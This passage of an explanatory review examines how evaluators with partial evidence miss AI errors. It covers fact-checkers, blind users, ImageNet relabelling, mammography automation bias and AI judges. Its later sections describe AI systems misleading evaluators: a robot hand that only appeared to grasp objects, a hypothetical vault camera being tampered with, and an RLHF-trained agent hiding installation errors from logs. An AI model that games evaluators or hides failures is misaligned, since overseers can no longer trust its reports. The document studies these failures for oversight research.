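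*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar result for long factual answers, where AI annotators with a search tool matched the known answers more often than human annotators did. Time limits and fatigue are a plausible reason, since someone checking dozens of facts may well settle for the first page that seems to fit.

Automated searches can miss the evidence for a true claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives an example in which SAFE checked a true fact about the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla. Its searches kept returning the same short snippet, which gave his date of birth and profession, so SAFE marked the fact as unsupported. A method that used Wikipedia got it right.

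*NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI news reporting, found only moderate agreement among expert evaluators on whether claims were true (alpha 0.39). A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had marked as false and the experts had marked as true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One claim, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The review covered only these disagreements, so it could not reveal false claims that both the judge and the experts had accepted.

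Specialist knowledge doesn't solve the problem either. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. Checking the reports' citations would not have been enough, because some claims had none and a cited paper may be out of date or disputed. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, and they had inserted an error into 120 of these.

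The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. If we count each verdict as either supported or unsupported, the specialists made 56 mistakes. Only 23 of the claims were sound, so the specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones, a false positive rate of at least 27.5%.

The specialists did much better when they no longer had to find all the evidence themselves. In three further rounds, they reviewed the verdicts of increasingly capable AI agents, along with the agents' evidence and reasoning, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the first of these rounds, correct agent verdicts led them to fix 32 of their mistakes, and wrong ones misled them on 4 claims. They corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the agent had both got wrong.

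The claims were the same throughout, so the improvement isn't due to easier questions. But the specialists got several more chances to think about each claim, and Huang and colleagues did not include a group that tried again without help. The work was also slow, taking more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim including the later rounds.

Showing people an AI's explanation is riskier than showing them the evidence it is based on. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowdworkers checked claims using either retrieved passages or explanations from a language model. Those given explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but relied too heavily on wrong explanations.

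SAFE worked well on everyday facts but not on research reports. On the main test set, Huang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 55.9%, and it recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. It tended to reject a claim when a short search result did not confirm it, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread over a whole paper. The everyday and research claims differ in difficulty as well as in source, so comparing the results can't isolate how much accuracy is lost by having to search.

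The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurately models answer in four settings. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best overall result, scored 69.0% with a supplied document, 46.1% with an image, 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with web search. The low image score is not evidence that a shared image makes errors harder to catch, because the scores measure the models that answer, not the people or AI judges who check them, and each test has its own questions and marking rules. The memory test, for instance, uses only questions that were difficult for several open models.

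Many of the image questions also require knowledge that isn't in the picture. One shows an old Mexican locomotive and asks when it was introduced. A rater can read the number on the front of the train but can't see that the answer is 1949. People therefore wrote a list of relevant facts for each question, and an AI judge used the list to mark the answers. Even with a shared picture and a fact list, the judge caught 78% of the contradictions that people had found and missed about 22%.

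### Blind people and machine captions

Blind people who use AI to describe photographs have to evaluate claims about images they can't see. They are often experienced and careful users, so their difficulties give a good idea of what happens when a capable evaluator lacks the evidence.

In 2017 MacLeod and colleagues studied how blind people reacted to machine-written captions of pictures on social media. Participants trusted the captions a lot. When a caption did not fit the post it came with, they often imagined details that would reconcile the two instead of suspecting a mistake. Captions that stressed the chance of error made people more suspicious.

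Trust also depends on what is at stake. In *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2018), a seven-day diary study, blind people found machine descriptions useful for organising their photos. But when they wanted to post a photo on Facebook, they did not fully trust the descriptions and preferred to ask a sighted person.

Newer models write longer and more convincing descriptions. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rated answers by GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts. The blind and low-vision participants found all three kinds highly plausible, with an average rating of 0.84 out of 1. They also tended to judge the GPT-4V and expert answers more correct because of their detail, although each extra detail is another claim that could be wrong.

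Blind and sighted people differ in more than whether they can see the image, so a cleaner test has the same people rate a description before and after seeing the image. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) ran this test with sighted people in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* and compared their ratings with those of 16 blind or low-vision people. The two groups' ratings of quality and relevance were correlated, and whether the sighted raters had seen the image made little difference. But people had written these descriptions to be helpful, and the ratings were mostly of usefulness, which a reader can judge fairly well from the text and the surrounding article.

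Seeing the picture mattered much more for false descriptions. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used the same before-and-after design for 204 image descriptions from Wikipedia. At least one rater reported a possible error in 25 of them, such as an aircraft in the wrong corner of the picture. Raters scored these descriptions lower than the rest after seeing the image, but not before. The people, descriptions and questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that seeing the image made the difference. However, the number of faulty descriptions was small, and raters could see their earlier scores when they gave the second ones.

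That result also helps explain why having the article made so little difference in RoSE. Access to the source can completely change a rater's ability to notice a false but plausible detail while barely changing their general impression of the text. An average quality score may not show this change if few texts contain such an error.

Blind people have found other ways to check. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes people who used their other senses, tried a second app, asked a sighted person or practised with a tool where a mistake would do no harm. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested an automated version of trying a second app. Fifteen blind people, some of whom could perceive light, had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that were false, speculative or a matter of opinion. They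 worked from either one AI description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a summary of where the nine agreed and differed.

With a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image and rated its reliability at 5.78 out of 7. With the summary, they flagged 2.62 and rated reliability at 3.93. Across the 45 viewings in each condition, participants correctly identified 7 false claims with single descriptions and 63 with the summary. Mistaken flags rose less, from 5 to 13.

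Nine descriptions usually contain more false claims than one, so part of this ninefold increase came from having more errors to find. Chen and colleagues also chose images that are hard to describe, and they did not report what share of the errors participants caught. When participants had the summary, they based 94% of their flags on inconsistencies between descriptions. Comparing descriptions can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. If all three models misread a 6 mg dose on a medicine label as 8 mg, their descriptions will agree, and someone who can't see the label will have no reason to doubt them.

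## Evidence in view that evaluators still miss

Evaluators can misread evidence they can see, such as the dose on a medicine label. They may not know how to interpret a photograph, scan or video, and some patterns may be invisible to people altogether. A wrong suggestion can lead even a skilled reader to misinterpret an image. Sometimes nobody can answer the question from the image because of where the camera was.

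### Animals that ordinary raters can't tell apart

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used for over a decade to test image classifiers. Each photograph has one label from a list of 1,000 classes, including school buses, dog breeds and snake species. ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of each class, then asked people whether that class appeared in each picture.

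Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 photographs on which researchers report test scores. They kept the original label wherever a group of classifiers all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five crowdworkers judged up to eight candidate labels side by side, answering yes or no only if they were 95% sure. Seeing the candidates together prevented some easy mistakes. The original raters had accepted "quill" as the label for a feather boa, which is plausible when "feather boa" isn't offered as an alternative.

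For animals, Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth vote alongside those of the five crowdworkers, because it drew indirectly on expert websites. In a follow-up study, people reviewed classifier predictions that disagreed with the labels. They still could not decide on some of the animals, even with example photographs of the classes to compare. The new labels removed more than half of the old labelling mistakes overall, but were no better than the old ones for the finest distinctions. The crowdworkers could see every photograph but lacked the knowledge to tell these classes apart.

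Adding raters doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake. Suppose five people independently choose between two similar species and the majority decides. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if they tend to mistake the less familiar species for the other, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

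*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports errors that fit this pattern. Researchers and ecologists checked 13,450 ImageNet photographs in 269 classes, mostly of wild animals, and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. Careless slips spread evenly would have produced about six errors in each class of 50 photographs. In some classes, however, more than 90% of the labels were wrong, which suggests that people consistently mistook one animal for another.

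*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relabelling effort, in which seven trained annotators studied each group of classes before labelling it. The team also found about 12% of the original labels wrong, this time across all 50,000 photographs. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, an American species. The two evolved similar bodies separately and look nearly identical to a non-expert. The team confirmed the correction with evidence from outside the picture, by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

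Even these trained annotators missed things that a model caught. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. They rejected its answer in the other half, and Volkov and colleagues count the annotators as right in those cases. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models label images better together than alone, and that a language model beats crowdworkers without special training. But the annotators themselves judged who was right, so some may have given in to a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that model predictions may influence annotators, even though they presented the predictions anonymously and as optional.

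### Patterns that no doctor can see

Even specialists, who can correct a mislabelled snake, seem unable to see some patterns in medical images. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher "Black" score to a random image from a Black patient than to a random image from a patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5. On chest X-rays the models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, including 0.96 to 0.98 on images from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data.

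The researchers looked for a simple explanation and did not find one. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and recorded diseases did so with an AUC of at most 0.61. Models could still predict race after the researchers removed information about bone density or cropped and blurred the images. *Not Color Blind* (2021) notes that experts could not use some of the altered images for diagnosis, and extends the finding to retinal photographs, including black-and-white maps of the blood vessels. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier models that predicted a patient's sex from retinal scans.

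The claim that doctors can't identify a patient's race from such images rests mainly on medicine having no known, reliable marker of race in them. If that is right, neither more time nor a second opinion will enable doctors to do it.

A model may learn to detect race in medical images while being trained for something else. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network they had trained only to find disease, then trained a small classifier on its internal features. The classifier predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. This doesn't prove that the network used race when it diagnosed patients. But the researchers warn that if a model used race and misclassified every Black patient, radiologists would not be able to tell from the same images.

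The warning applies more to the cause of the errors than to each error. If a model misses a visible pneumonia, a radiologist with the X-ray can catch the mistake, but can't see that the missed cases belong disproportionately to one group of patients. Someone with the hospital's records could find that out by comparing error rates between groups, even without knowing what the model had detected in the images. Radiologists don't usually have that information when they read a scan.

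### A wrong suggestion next to the scan

Readers who have the skill may still fail to use it when an AI system has already offered an answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

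| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right. Experience helped a lot when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of those mammograms, although they could see the images.

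These figures probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions at the start served to build trust. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from incorrect ones. Separating the two would require radiologists to read the same mammograms unaided.

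In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI system had missed. The median number of these that readers found was 10 (71%) without AI and 5.5 (39%) with it.

The readers' accuracy fell on cancers they had mostly been able to find, so this result is better evidence of harm than the earlier experiment. The cause is less clear. Eye-tracking showed that on the missed cancers they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6% that seems too small to explain most of the misses. A reader can also look straight at a lesion and dismiss it because the AI system hasn't marked it.

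A second result complicates the explanation. The set also had 14 cases without cancer that the AI system had wrongly flagged, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did with AI, even though the system displayed three prompts. If readers had simply followed the AI system, they should have raised more false alarms on these cases with AI than without it. Both results would make sense if readers were generally less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round. The study can't rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first.

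An AI system can mislead radiologists even when they record their own opinion before seeing its grade. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 trial, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI system's grades by one category. When readers saw the altered grade first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they recorded their own judgment first, they changed a correct reading to match the altered grade in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

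In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still advises trainees to form their own reading first, calling it the easiest protection available. His trial only weakly supports this advice, since the order made little difference. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI system had a larger effect, cutting the two rates to 17.8% and 17.2%. But they appeared only in the last of three phases, when the readers had already seen the mammograms twice. Pesapane also warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

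Suggestions can also direct attention to the right place. In a study reported in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time looking at regions that contained real lesions. Hall's *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (2026) describes a larger study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists close to that of breast specialists. These results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, who deliberately included many cases the AI system had got wrong. A system that is usually right can improve the average result while making its own mistakes harder for people to catch.

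Distrust may not be enough to prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Someone who grades a model's caption or diagnosis is in much the same position as the radiologists who saw the suggestion first, because the model's answer is part of what they are given. A rater who reads "three white mugs" before looking at the kitchen counter may look less carefully than one who first writes down what is on it. For a long caption, writing an independent description takes more work and may still omit the disputed detail. An easier precaution is to turn some claims into open questions, such as "What colour are the mugs?", and have raters answer them before they read the caption.

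### What the camera leaves out

In early work on RLHF by OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot hand fooled its raters by getting between the camera and the object. According to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a person saw pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the clip that looked closer to the goal.

The raters could see every pixel of the clip, but a single camera does not record depth. In a simple model of a camera, a point at position (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance from the lens, appears in the picture at (X/Z, Y/Z). An object at (0.2, 0.1, 2) and a fingertip at (0.1, 0.05, 1) therefore both appear at (0.1, 0.05), although the fingertip is only half as far away. People can sometimes infer the difference from apparent size or shadows, but a plain simulated scene has few such clues.

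Raters preferred clips in which the hand seemed to touch the object, so the training rewarded a hand that only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about a harder version of this problem. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating locks, doors and other machinery. A component called the predictor uses the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve of.

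Some of these actions may be too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. If the two videos are identical, an evaluator will give them the same grade, however carefully they watch. Yet the predictor must somehow account for the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show. The evaluator sees the same video as the system but lacks the system's understanding of how it came about.

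More cameras would help, especially if they watched each other. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. They also think it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

They would prefer to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they imagine adding a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but two quite different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. The direct translator reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

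The two reporters give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and people can't supply correct training answers for those cases. If people also make mistakes in the simple cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. So evidence that seems adequate for every training question may not show which reporter training has produced.

ImageNet offers a mild real-world parallel to the hypothetical vault. Many of its photographs show several objects but have only one official label. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one for 29.9% of the photographs in this class. Two leading classifiers matched it for 71.1%. They had evidently learned which correct label the labelling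 process tended to favour, as well as what was in the picture. No one was deceived, but the result shows that training on people's labels can teach a model to predict which labels people will choose.

### AI judges that hardly use the picture

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and developers can give it the same image they gave the model it is judging. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference the image makes. Each judge received a question about an image, along with two answers, and picked the better answer. Accuracy was the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the answer people had preferred.

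The researchers defined an image reliance score as

IRS = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image.

GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a set of 7,756 comparisons. The difference between the two scores, called the image reliance score, was 3.2 points on a second set, VL-RewardBench. None of the six models tested gained much more than 4 points from the image on either set, and two did slightly worse with it on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

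To find out what the judges were relying on instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and pick the more informative one, meaning the one with more explanation, context or detail. They then divided the comparisons according to whether people had preferred that answer or the other one. Informativeness bias is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

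IB = accuracy when the more informative answer is better − accuracy when it is worse.

One picture shows a park bench, and the question asks for the name of the park. The first answer says that the picture doesn't show the name. The second gives a name and falsely claims that it is written on the bench. The judge chose the second answer, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly said that the name could not be determined. Zou and colleagues give several similar examples in which the model could evidently read the picture but did not use that information when judging.

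The table gives results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in per cent. BIRCH is the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Judge | With image | Without image | More informative answer better | More informative answer worse | With image and BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 75.1 |
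| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 71.2 |

GPT-4o chose the better answer in 85.3% of comparisons where that answer was the more informative one, but in only 26.3% where it was the less informative one, an informativeness bias of 59 points. Its overall accuracy reached about 66% (0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3) only because the more informative answer was better in 68% of the comparisons. If the two kinds of comparison were equally common, its accuracy would fall to about 56%. A judge that always chose the more informative answer without looking at the image would have scored about 68%, slightly better than GPT-4o did with the image.

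The image did have some effect on judges, who favoured informative answers even more strongly without it, by up to 18.6 points. A low image reliance score means only that the image added little to overall accuracy. A judge could use the image often and still score near zero if doing so corrected some judgments and made as many others wrong.

Length doesn't fully explain the bias either. GPT-4o still had a bias of 44.6 points, down from 59.0, after Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers without adding information. The measure may overstate GPT-4o's bias in particular, because GPT-4o also decided which answers were more informative, and a model is likely to agree with itself. But people agreed with 91% of those decisions in a sample of 100, and the other judges in the table also had biases of at least 40 points.

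BIRCH has the judge correct each answer against the image before comparing the answers. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747" but the picture doesn't show the exact model, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and explains why. It then merges the corrected answers into one text, called an anchor, and chooses the original answer that compares better with it. This roughly doubled the time per comparison for one judge, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

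BIRCH's largest gain was 9.8 points, for Llama on MLLM-as-a-Judge, while weaker models such as LLaVA-1.5 gained less than 4. This fits the idea that the stronger judges had unused visual skill, since BIRCH can only help a judge that can correct the answers. A simpler method, in which the judge first wrote its own answer and used it for comparison, slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 65.1%. The judge tended to reject true details that its own answer left out. Giving GPT-4o a caption of the image did not help either, because the caption might not mention the disputed detail.

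Much of the bias remained with BIRCH. GPT-4o chose correctly in only 45.3% of the comparisons where the more informative answer was worse, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. In one failure, the judge left a figure of 5.2 million in the anchor when the correct figure was 5,200 million. In another, the anchor was accurate but the judge still chose the more detailed answer.

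The study can't show whether people have the same weakness. Zou and colleagues treat human preferences as the correct answers, so people score 100% in both groups and have an informativeness bias of zero by definition. Yet the researchers found many errors in the human labels and corrected them by hand before testing the judges. In one example, the answer labelled as better gave a count of 27 flags and the other said there were too many to count, although the picture clearly showed far more than 27. That looks like a preference for a specific but false answer. A fair comparison would need a separate answer key and new human raters to score against it.

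Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge without BIRCH, and adding BIRCH raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 73.4%. Later models can read images better, but that may not be enough to fix the problem, because the low scores came partly from judges not using skills they had. There is some indirect evidence on newer judges. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately on the number of hallucinations in the *ClaimDiff-RL* captions, so at least one of them must have missed errors or reported false ones, though possibly for reasons other than a preference for detail. Developers can easily test a current judge by removing the image and counting how many of its verdicts change, particularly on pairs where the more detailed answer is known to be wrong.

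### Turning access into perception

An evaluator who has the evidence also needs enough time to examine it. Raters who get three minutes with a long story have access to the whole text but can't read most of it. Even a photograph can take longer to examine than expected. Volkov and colleagues first told their annotators to label every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, so the labels depended on how hard each person chose to look. The researchers then limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. This made the labels more consistent, but they no longer covered everything in the picture.

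Besides time, the evaluator needs the skill to interpret the evidence, enough evidence in view to settle the question, and a reason to look at the relevant part. Strength in one of these doesn't make up for weakness in another. If each of the four requirements is met for 90% of a model's errors, independently of the others, the evaluator will catch only about 66% of the errors (0.9⁴).

When evaluators miss errors in evidence they can see, developers can look for the cause by changing one condition at a time. They can give the same raters more time, show the same images to a specialist, add another camera angle, or ask a direct question about the disputed detail without showing the model's answer. If the evaluator answers the direct question correctly, as the judge looking at the park bench did, they could already see and recognize the detail, and better instructions or a different order of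 work may be enough. If they answer incorrectly, telling them to check the image more carefully is unlikely to help.

Even an experienced radiologist with unlimited time, asked directly to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, has no known sign to look for. Oversight in such cases has to use other evidence, such as the model's error rates in different groups of patients, even though the evaluator can see every pixel the model sees.

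## What training learns from feedback on partial observations

Training on human feedback can reward a model for appearing to succeed, as it did with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF teaches when the evaluator sees only part of what a model did. Their main example is an agent that installs software while a person reads the log.

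### What happened and what the evaluator thinks happened

The agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. A state is the complete condition of the computer at one moment, and each run passes through a sequence of states, s. The evaluator assigns a reward to each state, and the run's true value, its return G(s), is the sum of those rewards. Installed drivers earn 1 point, a working copy of CUDA earns another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5.

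The evaluator can't see the states, only an observation O(s), which here is the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that throws away error messages. If CUDA then fails, the log looks just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, by an extra penalty r. With r = 1, the possible runs are:

| After installing the drivers, the agent | Log | True return |
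|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Drivers installed | 1 |
| Tried CUDA with normal logging and failed | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| Tried CUDA with errors hidden and failed | Drivers installed | −5 |
| Installed CUDA, with or without errors hidden | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |

When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Lang and colleagues write this guess as a belief B(s | o), the probability the evaluator assigns to a run s after seeing observation o. If the evaluator thinks the two explanations are equally likely, this log has an expected return of −2, the average of the two returns, 1 and −5.

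Under Boltzmann rationality, a standard assumption about how people compare two runs, people choose the better run more reliably when the difference in return is larger. An evaluator who saw everything would prefer run s to run s′ with probability σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how sensitive the person is to differences. Lang and colleagues keep this rule but replace each true return with the return the evaluator expects from the log. With β = 1, an evaluator who saw everything would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 27% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the logs would prefer it 88% of the time, because they would expect a return of −2 from the hidden failure and −4 from the visible one.

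Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen the whole of both runs. It works backwards from the choices to the returns, so if one run beats another 88% of the time, the reward model concludes that it is worth 2 points more. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns one of two quantities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to training:

With full observation: G(s)

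With partial observation: G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all runs s′

Training then searches for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest average score. The average of G over the runs that a policy π produces is its true value J(π), and the average of G_obs is its apparent value J_obs(π). With partial observation, training therefore maximises J_obs, which is how good the agent's runs look to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues show that the same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model.

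### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can misjudge a run in either direction, so there are two kinds of error:

Overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

When the evaluator scores the silent log at −2, it overestimates a run with a hidden failure by 3 points and underestimates a run where the agent stopped by 3. A policy's overestimation and underestimation are the averages of these two errors over its runs.

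Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference, normally the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation than the reference and a higher apparent value. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation than the reference and a lower true value. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

Overjustification gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but the model does less useful work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next. Explaining the old work for the full hour would inform the adviser better but waste most of the meeting.

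Their central theorem is that a policy that maximizes apparent value but not true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that maximizes true value but not apparent value. The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same observation, that the evaluator follows the choice rule, that comparisons are unlimited and that the reward model wrongly assumes full observation. The evaluator's belief can be any probability distribution, however unreasonable.

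The proof starts with a single run, where at most one of the two errors can be above zero. Overestimation minus underestimation therefore equals apparent return minus true return, both for each run and on average for a policy. The learned policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. That can only happen if it has more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with the higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower true value is overjustification.

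Most of this argument doesn't depend on how people choose. The same arithmetic applies whenever one policy looks better than another but is worse. The assumptions about raters and data are there to show that training will move toward the policy that looks best.

### The belief at which the agent starts hiding errors

Suppose that half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed. The agent's three sensible policies then have these average returns:

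| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Suspicion here is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. When suspicion is 50%, RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, even though normal logging is actually better. The evaluator overestimates hiding errors by 1.5 points on average and doesn't overestimate normal logging, so this is deceptive inflation. When suspicion is 90%, RLHF trains the agent to log normally, and the partial log does no harm.

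The agent stops hiding failures once a silent log looks worse to the evaluator than a logged failure. If the evaluator suspects with probability p that a silent log hides a failure, the log's expected return is 1 − 6p, which equals the logged failure's −4 when p is 5/6, about 83%. For a hiding penalty of r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r). At r = 5, a suspicion just over 50% stops the agent hiding failures. At r = 0, hiding looks better unless the evaluator is certain the agent hid a failure, but the evaluator then has no objection to hiding. Lang and colleagues trained agents in simulation across a range of penalties and beliefs, and the agents switched where the formula predicted.

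Telling raters to be suspicious backfires when CUDA is unlikely to install. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. An evaluator with 90% suspicion values the resulting silent log at −4.4. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to try CUDA with normal logging, because a visible failure proves that the agent isn't hiding one. That policy has a true value of −2.5, so this overjustification lowers the true return by 3.5 points.

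Changing the evaluator's level of suspicion would not help in this case. Stopping always produces a silent log, while trying CUDA with errors hidden produces either the same silent log or a visible success. Trying with errors hidden therefore looks better than stopping, however low the chance of success.

In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library. Normal logging now records only errors, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy could mean that it installed properly or that the agent never tried. Verbose logging also records successes, but the evaluator dislikes the clutter. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failed attempt loses 1, and half of attempts succeed. If the evaluator deducts 1 point for the clutter, the best policy is to try installing NumPy with normal logging.

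Standard RLHF never produces that policy, whatever the evaluator believes. If the evaluator puts the probability that silence means success above 30%, the agent learns to stop after Python and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. Below 30%, it learns to use verbose logging, which is overjustification. Simulated training matched the predicted switching points except in four cases, where the agent used verbose logging but the theory predicted it would stop.

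### What knowing the evaluator's belief can repair

A developer who knew what the evaluator believed had happened could include it in the reward model and look for rewards that explain the evaluator's choices given that belief. If an evaluator calls a hidden failure acceptable because they think the agent stopped, the approval should count as approval of stopping.

Correcting for the evaluator's partial view works well when the evidence is noisy rather than missing. Lang and colleagues give an example with two actions worth −1 and 2, where the observation identifies the action correctly two thirds of the time. An evaluator who knows this and initially considers both actions equally likely expects a return of 0 after one observation and 1 after the other. The difference appears to be 1 when it is really 3. With enough comparisons, anyone who knows the error rate can recover the true difference.

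Missing evidence can leave the reward ambiguous no matter how many comparisons the evaluator makes. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, training can learn only the average reward for the two kinds of success from their choices, which is 10. A reward of 10 for each fits the feedback perfectly, but so do rewards of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors hidden. The second set of rewards would teach the agent to hide errors.

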